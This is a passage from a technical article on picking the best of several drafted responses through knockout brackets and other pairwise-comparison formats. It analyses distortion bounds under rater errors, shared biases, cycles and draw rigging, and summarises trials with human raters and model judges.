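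The extra labels give a stronger guarantee because Knockout allows a shortfall of only 10 points in total. The sampled bracket allows 10 points in every match, so the shortfalls along a chain of four wins could add up to 40. If the population's votes meet the two conditions, Knockout's winner has a share of at least 40% against every other draft, including the one with the lowest cost. If users also vote by distance without errors, the winner's distortion is at most 2/0.4 − 1 = 4, regardless of the number of drafts.

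However, the preferences of users with different tastes may not meet those conditions. In the earlier example with drafts on a line, the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no ranking by quality fits them. Falahatgar and colleagues cite proofs that, without restrictions on the probabilities, finding the best of m items takes on the order of m² comparisons. The distance theory allows such cycles, but its factor grows with the number of rounds.

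### Errors that fade as the gap grows

A constant error rate treats a user who finds one draft perfect and the other useless like a user who can hardly tell them apart. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that people are more reliable when they feel strongly. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add this to the distance theory. In the version of their model discussed here, a rater v votes for x over y with probability

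$$\frac{d(v,y)^{\theta}}{d(v,x)^{\theta}+d(v,y)^{\theta}}$$

The parameter θ sets how reliable raters are. With θ = 2, a rater who is twice as close to x as to y votes for x 80% of the time, and one who is three times as close does so 90% of the time. A rater exactly at x always votes for x. As θ grows, the raters' error rate approaches zero.

With θ = 2, the self-agreement of 73.9% for strong preferences would mean that the preferred response was about 2.3 times as close as the other. For slight preferences, the ratio would be about 1.6. Both ratios are plausible, but they don't test the model.

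Such errors can improve the guarantee. In the earlier example that gave a factor of 3, half of the raters were at b and half were midway between a and b. In this model, the raters in the middle split evenly, so b gets 75% of the votes.

For a to win when θ = 2, the raters who aren't at b have to be much closer to a. In the worst arrangement, 41% of raters are at b and 59% are about 71% of the way to a. The second group votes for a 85% of the time, so a receives half of all votes. The average distance is 0.59 × 0.71 = 0.41 from b and 0.59 from a, a ratio of √2, or about 1.41. Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that no arrangement is worse when the number of raters is large. The worst-case ratio is 1.43 for θ = 1.5 and 1.84 for θ = 4, and it approaches 3 as errors disappear.

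The same result also lowers the distortion limit for Copeland's rule, whose winner, if it is not the best response itself, either beats the best response or beats a response that does. Multiplying the limits for the two matches gives a distortion of at most 2 when θ = 2, for any number of responses, compared with a limit of 5 without errors.

### Rules that lose their guarantees

Random Dictator publishes the favourite of one randomly chosen rater. Without errors, its expected distortion is at most 3. In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, a rater choosing from the full list names a response with probability proportional to 1/d^θ, where d is the distance between the rater and the response. Distortion then grows with the number of responses, because each additional poor response gives the rater another chance to name the wrong favourite.

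Suppose θ = 2 and all but one of the n raters are at b. The other 15 drafts are together at distance 1 from b, and the last rater is a quarter of the way towards them. This rater names b 37.5% of the time and another draft 62.5% of the time. Draft b's total distance from the raters is 0.25, while each other draft's is about n, or about 4n times as large. The method draws this rater with probability 1/n, so the expected distortion is about 1 + 0.625 × 4 = 3.5. If the rater's position is chosen to maximize the expected distortion, this kind of example gives (√m + 3)/2 for m drafts, which is 9.5 for 256.

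The version of Plurality Veto in which every rater gives one point and takes one away guarantees a distortion of at most 3 when raters make no errors. Goyal and Sarmasarkar prove that when θ = 2, its distortion grows at least as fast as the cube root of m.

A case with 1,000 drafts shows why. Draft b is at 0 and the other 999 are at 1, while 10% of raters are at 1 and 90% are at 0.1. The raters at 0.1 are nine times as close to b as to any other draft, but they name b first only 7.5% of the time because there are so many others. Draft b therefore receives points from about 6.8% of all raters. The 10% of raters at 1 always rank b last and take those points away, so another draft wins, and its average distance from the raters is 4.3 times that of b.

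### What this means for the bracket

There seems to be no published bound for the bracket in this model. Goyal and Sarmasarkar don't analyse it and leave other rules based on pairwise results to future work. Their limit for a single match gives a first estimate, however. Suppose enough people vote in each match that the winner is the response with at least half of the expected votes. With θ = 2, each link in a chain of wins then multiplies the cost by at most √2. If m is a power of 2, a chain of log₂ m wins gives a factor of

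$$\left(\sqrt2\right)^{\log_2 m}=\sqrt m$$

This is 4 for 16 drafts and 16 for 256, below the error-free factors of 9 and 17. For 512 drafts it is 22.6, above the error-free factor of 19.

As in the error-free case, adding losses gives a better bound than multiplying them. Suppose x beats y, and let w(v) be the probability that rater v votes for x. With θ = 2,

$$w(v)\,d(v,x)=\frac{d(v,x)\,d(v,y)^2}{d(v,x)^2+d(v,y)^2}\le \tfrac12\,d(v,y)$$

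because 2·d(v,x)·d(v,y) is never more than d(v,x)² + d(v,y)². Adding this up over all raters gives

$$\sum_v w(v)\,d(v,x)\le\tfrac12\,\text{cost}(y)$$

Since x has at least half of the expected votes, the weights w(v) add up to at least n/2. If they add up to more, we can scale them down until they add up to n/2, which only lowers the left-hand side. The weights now describe half of the population, with some raters split between the two halves. For example, a rater with weight 0.7 contributes 0.7 to this half and 0.3 to the other.

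The total distance of this half from x is at most ½ · cost(y). Now replace the other half with it, going through the best draft b, as in the proof for faultless raters. Where a rater belongs partly to both halves, the shared part stays in place, so no one's distance from b counts more than once. The replacement adds at most cost(b), and therefore

$$\text{cost}(x)\le 2\cdot\tfrac12\,\text{cost}(y)+\text{cost}(b)=\text{cost}(y)+\text{cost}(b)$$

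Each win thus multiplies the factor by at most √2 and adds at most 1 to it, so the lower limit applies. Starting from b, the factors after one to four wins are at most 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 3.83. From the fourth win on, each round adds at most 1, compared with 2 for faultless raters.

| Responses | Without errors | θ = 2, multiplying | θ = 2, using the lower limit at each win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 4 | 3.83 |
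| 64 | 13 | 8 | 5.83 |
| 256 | 17 | 16 | 7.83 |
| 1,024 | 21 | 32 | 9.83 |

With 256 drafts, the bracket's limit is 7.83, below the 9.5 that Random Dictator can reach, whereas without errors the bracket's factor was 17 and Random Dictator's was 3. The bracket needs far more labels to achieve this, because it relies on votes by many people and Random Dictator needs only one person.

The model's assumption that a rater located exactly at a draft never votes against it is optimistic, because people sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. If 1% of votes are such mistakes, the expected distortion of a bracket with one rater per match is unbounded again. Matches decided by many raters are much less sensitive, because a 1% error rate shrinks every expected margin by 2% and leaves the expected majority on the same side.

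## Errors that more votes do not remove

Extra votes cancel errors that raters make independently and at random. They don't help when the same feature of a draft misleads many raters, or when raters can't tell two drafts apart. A bracket can still have a guarantee in these cases, but the guarantee depends on how many votes are wrong and how much the drafts differ.

### A limited share of wrong votes

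Suppose that in every match, at most a share ε of the population votes against their own preference. These people can err for any reason, even all in the same direction, and can be different people in each match. The winner gets at least half of the votes, and at most ε of the population voted for it by mistake, so at least ½ − ε of the population prefers it to the loser.

Kempe's lemma needs only a lower limit on the true shares, so it still applies. For 16 drafts, the longest chain has five responses, which gives

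$$\text{distortion}\ \le\ \frac{4}{\tfrac12-\varepsilon}+1$$

| Wrong votes in each match, at most | Lowest true share of a winner | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 40% | 11 |
| 25% | 25% | 17 |
| 40% | 10% | 41 |
| 49% | 1% | 401 |
| 50% | 0% | no limit |

The guarantee disappears when half the votes are mistaken. If every user is very close to draft b and far from draft a, but half of them vote for a by mistake, the match is a tie, and the tie-break can favour a. As the users move closer to b, the ratio of their total distance from a to their total distance from b grows without limit.

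When ε, the share of mistaken votes, is below one half, some of a's voters must really prefer it. By the triangle inequality, their distance from b is at least half the distance between the two drafts, so b can't be nearly perfect for everyone. With ε = 25%, the worst single match has a quarter of the users midway between the drafts and the rest at b. The users midway vote for a, and so do a third of the users at b, by mistake. The match is again a tie, but a's total distance from the users is now only seven times b's.

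The table assumes the worst case in every match. If 40% of the votes are wrong in one match of a chain of four wins and none are wrong in the other three, Kempe's general version of the lemma lowers the limit from 41 to 25.

Wrong votes of this kind add to the uncertainty from sampling. With 286 random raters per match, each winner had a true share of at least 40% with 95% probability. If 10% of the population would also vote against their own preference, this lower bound falls from 40% to 30%, and the factor rises from 11 to 14.3. Hiring more raters can bring the factor back towards 11, but not to 9.

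A limited share is a reasonable assumption when the errors come from a few careless people. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed translations with errors already marked, including some false marks planted on purpose. On average the raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority of raters often left them in place.

### Drafts that are hard to tell apart

If two responses are very similar, more than half of the raters could pick the worse one, and the limit above would no longer apply. But choosing the worse of two similar responses does little harm. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) models this by giving every response a value on a single scale of quality. If two values differ by more than a fixed threshold, the better response wins. Otherwise either response can win, and the analysis assumes the most damaging result.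 The threshold corresponds to what psychologists call the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus such as brightness that a person can reliably detect.

In a bracket, the best remaining draft can lose only to one that is at most one threshold worse. Each round therefore lowers the best remaining value by at most one threshold, so the winner of a 16-draft bracket is at most four thresholds below the best draft. A loss of four is possible if five drafts have values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 thresholds and the other 11 are far worse. The draft at 4 could lose to the draft at 3 in the first round, which could lose to the draft at 2 in the second, which could lose to the draft at 1 in the third, which could lose to the draft at 0 in the final. This requires the same draw as the earlier example with drafts on a line, which has a chance of about 1 in 512 if the draw is random.

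Large losses are more likely with other sets of values. Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues (2016), in *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators and an Application to Density Estimation*, simulated large brackets with one response at 4, a tenth of the field at 3, and the rest at 0, 1 and 2. For suitable numbers of 1s and 2s, a random draw had a substantial chance of producing a winner more than three thresholds below the best response. They leave open exactly how well a simple knockout with a random draw can do.

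#### Why a round-robin loses at most two thresholds

In a round-robin, the draft with the most wins is at most two thresholds below the best. Suppose draft y is more than two thresholds below the best. Any draft that y beats is at most one threshold better than y, so it is more than one threshold below the best, and the best draft beats it too. The best draft also beats y, so it has more wins than y, and y can't come first.

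No method can guarantee a smaller loss. *Sorting and Selection in Rounds with Adversarial Comparisons* (Trevisan, 2023) explains why, using three responses with values 0, 1 and 2. The response at 0 can beat the one at 1, which can beat the one at 2, while the one at 2 beats the one at 0. These results form a cycle, so they can't be used to tell which response has which value.

Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose 15 of the company's drafts form a circle in which each beats the next seven, and the sixteenth loses to all of them. Any of the 15 could be the best, with the seven drafts it beats two thresholds below it and the seven that beat it one threshold below. Whatever method the company uses, the draft it picks can be two thresholds below the best with probability 7/15, or 47%. Acharya and colleagues prove this limit for any odd number of responses.

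#### Successive challengers

If a champion meets challengers one at a time, the final winner can fall many more thresholds below the best response, even when the order is random. Acharya and colleagues construct a case with one response at the top value and far more responses at each lower value, in which the worse response wins every near-tie. Because the lower values have more responses, some of them will probably arrive after the last response from the level above, so the champion's value drops one level at a time. In their example the loss reaches about log m / log log m thresholds with high probability, so it has no fixed bound as m grows.

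With 16 drafts, their construction has one draft at 2, three at 1 and twelve at 0. Counting all the possible orders and draws gives these chances:

| Winner | Successive challengers | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| The best draft | 25% | 77% |
| One threshold below | 8% | 0% |
| Two thresholds below | 67% | 23% |

In the bracket, the best draft can lose only to one of the three drafts at 1. It meets one of them in the first round with probability 3/15, and after that round most of them have already lost to drafts at 0. When the challengers come one at a time, any of the three can eliminate the best draft whenever it arrives.

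#### A knockout with a reserve

Acharya and colleagues also modify the knockout so that it loses at most three thresholds, with a failure probability of at most η. Before each round, they copy a random sample of the remaining responses into a reserve. The sample size is

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\eta}\,\log_2 m\right\rceil$$

The rounds continue until this many responses or fewer remain. Raters then compare the survivors and the reserve in a round-robin, and the response with the most wins is the final choice.

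The proof depends on how many responses are within one threshold of the best, since only they can eliminate it. If they are a small share of every round, the best response is unlikely to meet one and will probably reach the final group. If they are a large share of some round, the sample from that round almost certainly includes one. Either way, the final group probably contains a response within one threshold of the best, and the round-robin picks a response at most two thresholds worse than that.

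The number of matches is below

$$m+\tfrac12\,(\log_2 m)^4\left\lceil \frac1\eta\ln\frac1\eta\right\rceil^2$$

which is close to m when m is large enough. But for a failure probability of 5%, the second term is larger than the first until m exceeds a billion. For 16 drafts, the formula asks for a sample of 240, so the method is simply a round-robin of 120 matches.

The random procedure for finding a king is more useful to the company. It repeatedly draws a draft at random and keeps only the drafts that beat it. If the best draft is eliminated, the drawn draft is at most one threshold worse, and every remaining draft is at most one threshold worse than the drawn draft, so the total loss is at most two thresholds. Acharya and colleagues show that the procedure still needs at most 30 matches on average if the result of each near-tie is fixed before it starts. If those results can depend on earlier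 matches, it may need all 120.

#### Near-ties among users with different tastes

The threshold model has a single scale of quality, but a similar result holds for distances. Suppose a user may vote for the more distant of two drafts only if the difference is at most t. Take a chain of ℓ responses from the winner $x_1$ to the best draft b, and let $H_i$ again be half of the raters, all of whom voted for $x_i$ over $x_{i+1}$. Each of them is at most t further from $x_i$ than from $x_{i+1}$. In the earlier proof, $T_i$ was the total distance of $H_i$ from $x_i$. With n raters, each step down the chain now gives

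$$T_i\ \le\ T_{i+1}+\text{cost}(b)+\frac n2\,t$$

At the bottom of the chain, the total distance is at most cost(b) + (n/2)t. Adding all the steps gives

$$T_1\le(\ell-1)\left(\text{cost}(b)+\frac n2\,t\right)$$

The other half of the raters are, as before, at a total distance of at most $T_1$ + cost(b) from the winner. Therefore

$$\text{cost}(x_1)\ \le\ 2T_1+\text{cost}(b)\ \le\ (2\ell-1)\,\text{cost}(b)+(\ell-1)\,n\,t$$

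For 16 drafts, the winner's average distance is at most nine times that of the best draft, plus 4t, where t is the largest difference users can miss. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the best draft's average distance is 2 and t is 3, the limit is 30, compared with 18 if users missed no differences. The limit holds even if every user gets every near-tie wrong.

### Mistakes that many raters share

Errors are dangerous when most raters choose the wrong draft and the difference between the drafts matters. In *The Importance of Being Expert*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2015) tested whether more votes always help. They asked workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower which of two pictures had fewer dots (from 100 to 1,500) and which of two cars cost more (from $14,000 to $130,000). At least 21 workers answered each of 105 questions about dots and 154 about cars. The site ignored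 workers who got fewer than 70% of its test questions right.

For the dots and for cars with very different prices, the accuracy of the majority approached 100% as the number of votes grew. But for cars whose prices differed by up to 20%, accuracy levelled off at 60–70%. If each worker had independently had a 60% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 21 would have been right about 83% of the time. More likely, most workers were right on some pairs and most were wrong on others, perhaps because they judged by the same brand names and photographs. They may also have split almost evenly on some pairs, where 21 votes are too few to identify the right answer reliably.

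Length or a confident tone may influence raters of text the way a brand name does. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model answers were more satisfied with detailed answers and longer lists of references, even when their credibility was doubtful, and that dense information hid contradictions and factual errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds a similar problem with answers that sound too certain.

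Such votes are errors only if distance represents how well a draft serves users who act on it, rather than how much they enjoy reading it.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides a model judge's error into its average over many runs and the variation around that average. More runs reduce the variation but leave the average error unchanged, so they do not remove the judge's bias.

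#### Turning a shared error into a random one

The company can remove the effect of display order by randomizing it. Suppose 20% of users always choose the draft on the left, the rest vote by preference, and draft a has the same true share p in both groups. If everyone sees a on the left, it gets 0.2 + 0.8p of the votes. It can then win with a true share of only 37.5%, which raises the factor for 16 drafts to 11.7. If half of the users see a on the right, its expected share of the votes is 0.1 + 0.8p, and it needs a true share of 50%.

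Length is harder to deal with, because every rater sees the same difference in length between drafts. The company could make all its drafts a similar length, but then users who want a three-line answer would have no short draft to vote for. It can at least measure the effect by testing two versions of a draft that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports separate studies of this kind with human raters for length, structure, jargon and sycophancy.

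#### Asking experts

When raters make mistakes because they lack knowledge, a few experts can help where adding more ordinary raters can't. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues propose that ordinary workers first shorten the list and experts then choose from what is left.

For example, suppose ordinary users can't tell the best of the 16 drafts from three others but rank it above the remaining 12. In a round-robin, the best draft then loses at most three matches, so the company can discard every draft with four or more losses. At most seven drafts survive, because any eight drafts would average 3.5 losses each in the matches among themselves, so at least one would have four. The experts' round-robin then takes 21 matches instead of 120, and the draft with the most wins is at most two of the experts' smaller thresholds below the best. In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 items, combining ordinary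 workers with experts usually saved money only if an expert cost more than ten times as much as an ordinary worker.

This works for questions such as what a car costs, where everyone is looking for the same answer. But an expert may know which draft is accurate without knowing how much detail the company's users want.

#### Errors that repeat

In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) study errors that stay the same when a question is repeated. In their model, the items have one true order, and each pair has a single answer, which is right with a fixed probability above one half. Their example is a sports league, where each pair of teams has one result per season and nobody can replay the season.

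Suppose the majority of the company's users is wrong about each pair of drafts with probability 20%, independently of the other pairs. The best draft then wins its four matches in the bracket with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. One rater per match with random errors also gave 41%, and using 11 raters raised that to 95%. In this case, the probability stays at 41% even if all 200,000 users vote.

Comparing more pairs of drafts can help when collecting more votes on each pair can't. In a round-robin, the best draft has 15 results and wins 12 on average, while the second-best wins 11.4 and the worst only 3. The results therefore separate good drafts from bad ones but are little help in identifying the best of the top few. Braverman and Mossel look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest results and prove that, with high probability, it puts no item further from its true place than a constant times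 log m. This ranking can't reliably separate neighbours, because only one result compares them directly. If new answers to the same question were independent, asking each question on the order of log m times would be enough to recover the whole ranking.

A round-robin has this advantage only when errors are spread over different pairs. If users overrate one draft because it is long, that draft can win most of its 15 matches for the same reason, and a round-robin will choose it too.

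### Cycles and the draw

A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every user is consistent, and the theorem allows for this. A single user cannot consistently hold all three preferences, because that user would have to be closer to A than to B, closer to B than to C, and closer to C than to A, which is impossible. If a user votes this way and is not indifferent, one or two of the three votes are wrong, and the wrong votes count towards the share ε.

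A bracket can't show how common cycles are, where a user prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A draft that loses is out, so three drafts never all face each other. The company would have to ask some users about all three pairs separately. People who answer at random give a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. So if 5% of users give answers that form a cycle, it could be that 20% of users are guessing and the rest are consistent.

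Cycles in the majority's preferences can leave the result to the draw. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Four drafts have three possible draws:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | A–C | C |
| A–C, B–D | C–B | B |
| A–D, B–C | A–B | A |

Whichever draft starts against D wins, so anyone who knows the majority's preferences and arranges the draw can choose the winner. *On the Complexity of Schedule Control Problems for Knockout Tournaments* (Vu, Altman and Shoham, 2009) counts 315 draws for eight players and about 638 million for 16. It proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some balanced draw gives a chosen player at least a given chance of winning, so no fast method is known for large brackets. A computer could still check all the draws for 16 drafts. If the organiser can also choose the shape of the bracket, a player's chances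 are best when it plays only the final.

A random draw prevents this kind of rigging if the company makes the draw before it sees any votes and doesn't keep redrawing until a favoured draft wins. It also makes the worst result less likely. In the earlier example on a line, the drafts at 0, 2 and −2 can form such a cycle, and their costs are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. If the fourth draft is far away, someone who arranges the draw can make the worst of the three win, with a distortion of 5. In a random draw, each of the three wins a third of the time, so the distortion averages 3.

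Drawing the bracket at random doesn't correct mistaken votes. If most users wrongly prefer one long, confident draft to each of the other 15, that draft wins however the bracket is drawn.

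## What trials with human raters and model judges found

The guarantees so far describe the worst case. Trials can show how a bracket performs in ordinary cases and how many labels it uses compared with other formats. Most of the trials below counted how often a method found the system people prefer overall, or an answer known to be correct. None measured distortion, because nobody knew how far each rater was from each response.

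### Human comparisons of text-generation systems

In *Active Evaluation*, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022) replayed human judgments from 13 datasets to test methods for finding the top system, the one that wins more often than it loses against every other system. Each dataset covered between 7 and 28 systems that did the same task (translating, summarising, paraphrasing, correcting or generating text). At each step, a method chose two systems to compare and received a human judgment of their outputs on a randomly drawn input, which was either a preference for one or a tie. The researchers ran each method 200 times and counted the judgments it needed to identify the top system in at least 190 runs.

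| Dataset | Systems | Uniform sampling | Knockout | Single elimination | RMED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaBank (paraphrases) | 28 | 825,211 | 17,418 | 55,900 | 24,132 |
| E2E (sentences from structured data) | 16 | 65,739 | 7,708 | 15,000 | 3,753 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 11 | 5,893 | 4,953 | 9,045 | 1,162 |
| Finnish–English translation, 2015 | 14 | 2,837 | 5,104 | 6,953 | 1,707 |
| German–English translation, 2016 | 10 | 3,032 | 3,444 | 5,340 | 864 |

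Uniform sampling spreads its labels evenly over all pairs, like a round-robin. Knockout, the tournament by Falahatgar and colleagues, demands more precision in later rounds. Single elimination is a plain bracket. RMED, which has no bracket, estimates how likely each system is to be the best, picks a likely candidate and compares it with the system most likely to beat it.

With 28 systems, Knockout needed about 2% as many labels as uniform sampling and 28% fewer than RMED. But on the two translation datasets in the table, it needed more labels than uniform sampling. Single elimination did worse than uniform sampling on both of these and on the summaries. Uniform sampling needed only 31 labels per pair for Finnish, compared with 2,183 for ParaBank, so the best Finnish system probably stood out clearly, and a bracket saves few labels in that case.

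RMED needed fewer labels than Knockout on 10 of the 13 datasets, and on average 80% fewer than uniform sampling. It uses earlier answers to choose each pair, but in a test on one translation dataset, delays in receiving answers hardly changed the number of labels it needed, which suggests that raters may not have to work one at a time.

Every dataset had a system that beat all the others. Such a system wins any bracket if the system most raters prefer wins each match, so the brackets could fail only when a match had too few labels to identify that preference. The replay therefore measures how many labels reliable matches need, but it can't show how well a bracket works when there is a cycle among the best systems.

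E2E has 16 systems, the same as the company's number of drafts. Single elimination used 1,000 labels for each of its 15 matches, compared with the 286 per match that limited the company's distortion factor to 11. The replay needed more labels because its goal was to identify the top system, while the company only has to avoid a bad draft.

The two knockout methods also had an advantage over the others, which used their inventors' recommended settings. Mohankumar and Khapra tuned the knockout methods by hand on separate data because their results depended so much on the settings. On most datasets, they ran Knockout with a tolerance of 20 percentage points, a failure probability of 9% and γ = 0.6. By Knockout's formulas, these settings lower the maximum number of labels for 16 systems from the earlier 144,000 to about 11,500. Knockout still found the top system, but its guarantee doesn't cover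 these runs because the proof requires γ to be at least 1.

In 12 of the 13 datasets, raters ranked or scored several outputs side by side, and the researchers converted the results into pairwise comparisons. A person who ranks five translations produces ten comparisons, which can't contradict one another. Raters compared pairs directly only in the summary dataset, where Knockout needed only 16% fewer labels than uniform sampling and single elimination needed 53% more.

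The replay also chose a system over many inputs, rather than one response to one question. If most raters misjudged a particular translation, that affected only one input. When the company compares two drafts, the same kind of mistake decides the match. The translation systems date from 2015 and 2016, and the summarisers were early GPT-3-style models. Today's systems may be closer in quality, which would make the best one harder to find.

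#### Letting a model answer the easy questions

Mohankumar and Khapra also combined human labels with automatic measures of text quality. The method that needed the fewest human labels first used a measure to remove systems that looked weak, then had people judge only the pairs where the measure's prediction was uncertain. With a measure trained on human comparisons, this cut the number of human labels by a further 89% on average. For E2E, it fell from 3,753 to 40.

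The number of human labels needed depended on the measure. On a dataset of grammar corrections, the trained measure reduced it from 9,364 to 782, but an off-the-shelf measure raised it to 9,995. On the summaries, all the measures agreed with people less than half the time, so the researchers left that dataset out. They recommend labelling a few examples by hand first and using only human labels if the measure does little better than chance.

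### Model judges with different criteria

Other trials use only language models as judges, so they provide some evidence about tournament formats but little about human raters. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, a model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a bracket chose one. Five judges, usually run on a smaller model than the one that wrote the answers, decided each match. Each judge had its own instructions, such as comparing the logic of the two answers or looking for mistakes, and could abstain.

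The judges saw every pair in both orders, and a coin toss decided a judge's vote if its two verdicts disagreed. Using both orders was necessary because the judges chose the answer shown first only 32–36% of the time when judging answers by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025.

To test whether the criteria mattered, the researchers ran the same bracket with a judge that was asked only which solution was better, first with one vote per match and then with five. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct answer from those GPT-5.2 wrote. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions in many subjects, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

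| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no judge | 66.00 | 26.88 | 12.00 | 52.67 |
| Five criteria, each answer judged separately | 78.00 | 36.56 | 12.67 | 62.00 |
| Bracket, one general vote | 66.67 | 27.96 | 10.33 | 59.33 |
| Bracket, five general votes | 69.33 | 31.18 | 11.00 | 61.67 |
| Bracket, five criteria | 82.67 | 39.78 | 15.00 | 70.00 |

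Of the 150 AIME problems, the bracket solved 100 with one general vote, 104 with five general votes and 124 with five criteria. Five independent general votes should have added more than four problems. If each vote is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right 90% of the time. The five general votes probably shared most of their errors, because they came from the same model answering the same question.

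The bracket helped little without good judges. The researchers tested two answer-writing models on five tasks. In six of the ten comparisons, the bracket with five general votes did worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no judge.

The company could copy this method by asking some users which draft is more accurate and others which is clearer. That might reduce mistakes, but it would replace each user's overall preference with the company's criteria.

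With the five criteria, the majority chose the correct answer in 78.4–92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the task and the model that wrote the answers. Individual judges were also fairly consistent, with no cycle in their preferences for 89–98% of sets of three answers. Pure guessing without abstentions would give 75%. The majority's preferences, which decide the matches, could contain more or fewer cycles than those of individual judges.

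### When a knockout finds a correct answer

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, studied when a knockout finds a correct answer. According to *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, they proved that the probability of failure can approach zero. They assumed, among other things, that the model has some chance of writing a correct answer and that the judge does better than random guessing.

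To see how such a guarantee can work, suppose a model writes m responses, each independently correct with probability p. Whenever a correct response meets an incorrect one, k new votes decide the match. Each vote independently favours the correct response with probability c, above one half.

The bracket can fail in two ways. All the responses may be incorrect, which has probability $(1-p)^m$. Otherwise, choose one correct response and follow its place through the bracket. If it meets another correct response, a correct one advances whatever the votes. If it meets an incorrect one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of losing to $e^{-2k(c-1/2)^2}$. There are at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ matches on the way to the title, so

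$$P(\text{failure})\ \le\ (1-p)^m+\lceil\log_2 m\rceil\,e^{-2k(c-1/2)^2}$$

With 16 responses, p = 20%, c = 75% and 50 votes per match, the limit is 2.8% + 0.8% = 3.6%. With 32 responses, it falls to about 1%. Extra responses improve this guarantee without raising any factor, unlike in the distance theory, because they make it more likely that at least one response is correct.

The assumption about votes is the weak point. Five general votes brought only a small gain, which suggests that one judge's repeated votes contain many of the same errors.

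A bracket's chance of picking a correct response also depends on how many of the responses are correct. Suppose only one of 16 is correct and it wins each match with probability 78.4%, the lowest rate in the trial. If the results are independent, it wins all four matches only 38% of the time. Having several correct responses improves the odds, because if one is eliminated, another can still win.

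In the trial, with 16 answers per problem, the bracket's success at choosing a correct answer varied widely between benchmarks. For GPT-5.2's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, 28% of problems had at least one correct answer, and the bracket chose a correct one for 55% of those problems. On AIME, 87% of problems had a correct answer, and the bracket chose one for 98% of them.

### How much the draw and the format matter

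The researchers also repeated the eight-answer brackets with five random draws per problem. The score for GPT-5.2's answers ranged from 80.67% to 84.00% on AIME and from 36.56% to 40.86% on HMMT. The researchers consider this variation small, but the lowest HMMT score is the same as the score for judging each answer separately. Each score is also an average over 150 AIME or 93 HMMT problems, so lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out, which can't happen when a company has a single question and only one draw.

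Other formats gave the best answer more chances. In double elimination, an answer leaves after two defeats. In a Swiss tournament, nobody leaves, and each round pairs answers with similar records. On the chess-move task, the results for GPT-5.2's answers were:

| Format | Matches for 8 answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 7 | 70.00% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.33% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.33% |
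| Round-robin, most wins | 28 | 75.67% |

The models gave at least one correct answer to 80% of the 300 problems, so no format could score higher than that. The researchers conclude that the bracket captures most of the useful information in the full set of comparisons. Still, the round-robin picked a correct answer for 17 more problems than the bracket did, and it recovered more than half of the problems where the bracket had passed over a correct answer. On a second chess task, which scored the quality of each move, the bracket did best with one model's answers and double elimination did best with another's.

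#### Rare and common correct answers

PairJudge, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), is a model trained to compare mathematical solutions and pick one through a knockout. *Joint Consistency*, by Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), tested this kind of knockout with a general-purpose judge, using answers from many different models to problems from four mathematics competitions. It compared the knockout with Copeland's rule, Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry scores.

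The knockout was more accurate than the other three methods in all 12 tests (four competitions at three sample sizes each). But those methods considered only the four most common answers to each problem, so the comparison wasn't entirely fair.

The order changed when the answers came from weak models. In these tests, the other methods considered every answer.

| Source of answers | Random pick | Knockout | Copeland's rule | Bradley–Terry |
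|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weakest models | 11.2% | 9.3% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| 10 weakest models | 26.9% | 40.9% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 20 weakest models | 40.9% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| 30 weakest models | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.7% | 60.7% |

With the three weakest models, the knockout did worse than choosing an answer at random. The judge's comparisons still contained useful information, because Copeland's rule solved almost three times as many problems. A rare correct answer has to win every match in a knockout, but it can lose a comparison and still be chosen by a method that uses all the pairs. In one HMMT problem, the only correct answer was eliminated in the second round, where the judge gave it a 40% chance of being the better one. A method that combined all the comparisons with separate scores chose that answer.

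With 30 models, the knockout did much better, probably because correct answers had become common. An answer that many models give holds many places in the bracket, so it can survive several defeats. Yao and colleagues applied Copeland's rule in a way that counted each distinct answer only once. The company's 16 drafts are all different, so its best draft could not survive defeats in this way.

### Scoring each response separately

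Comparing responses isn't always better than scoring them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had a model write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems. Human experts marked all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers tested how well different methods, all using the same model as a judge, picked a good proof from each set.

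The best method was to score each proof separately five times and take the median. The proofs chosen this way had an average expert mark of 4.14, compared with 4.62 for the best proofs available. Proofs chosen by a judge that only labeled each one correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. A knockout and a round-robin both picked better proofs than the average one, but separate scoring did better than either, regardless of how many proofs there were to choose from.

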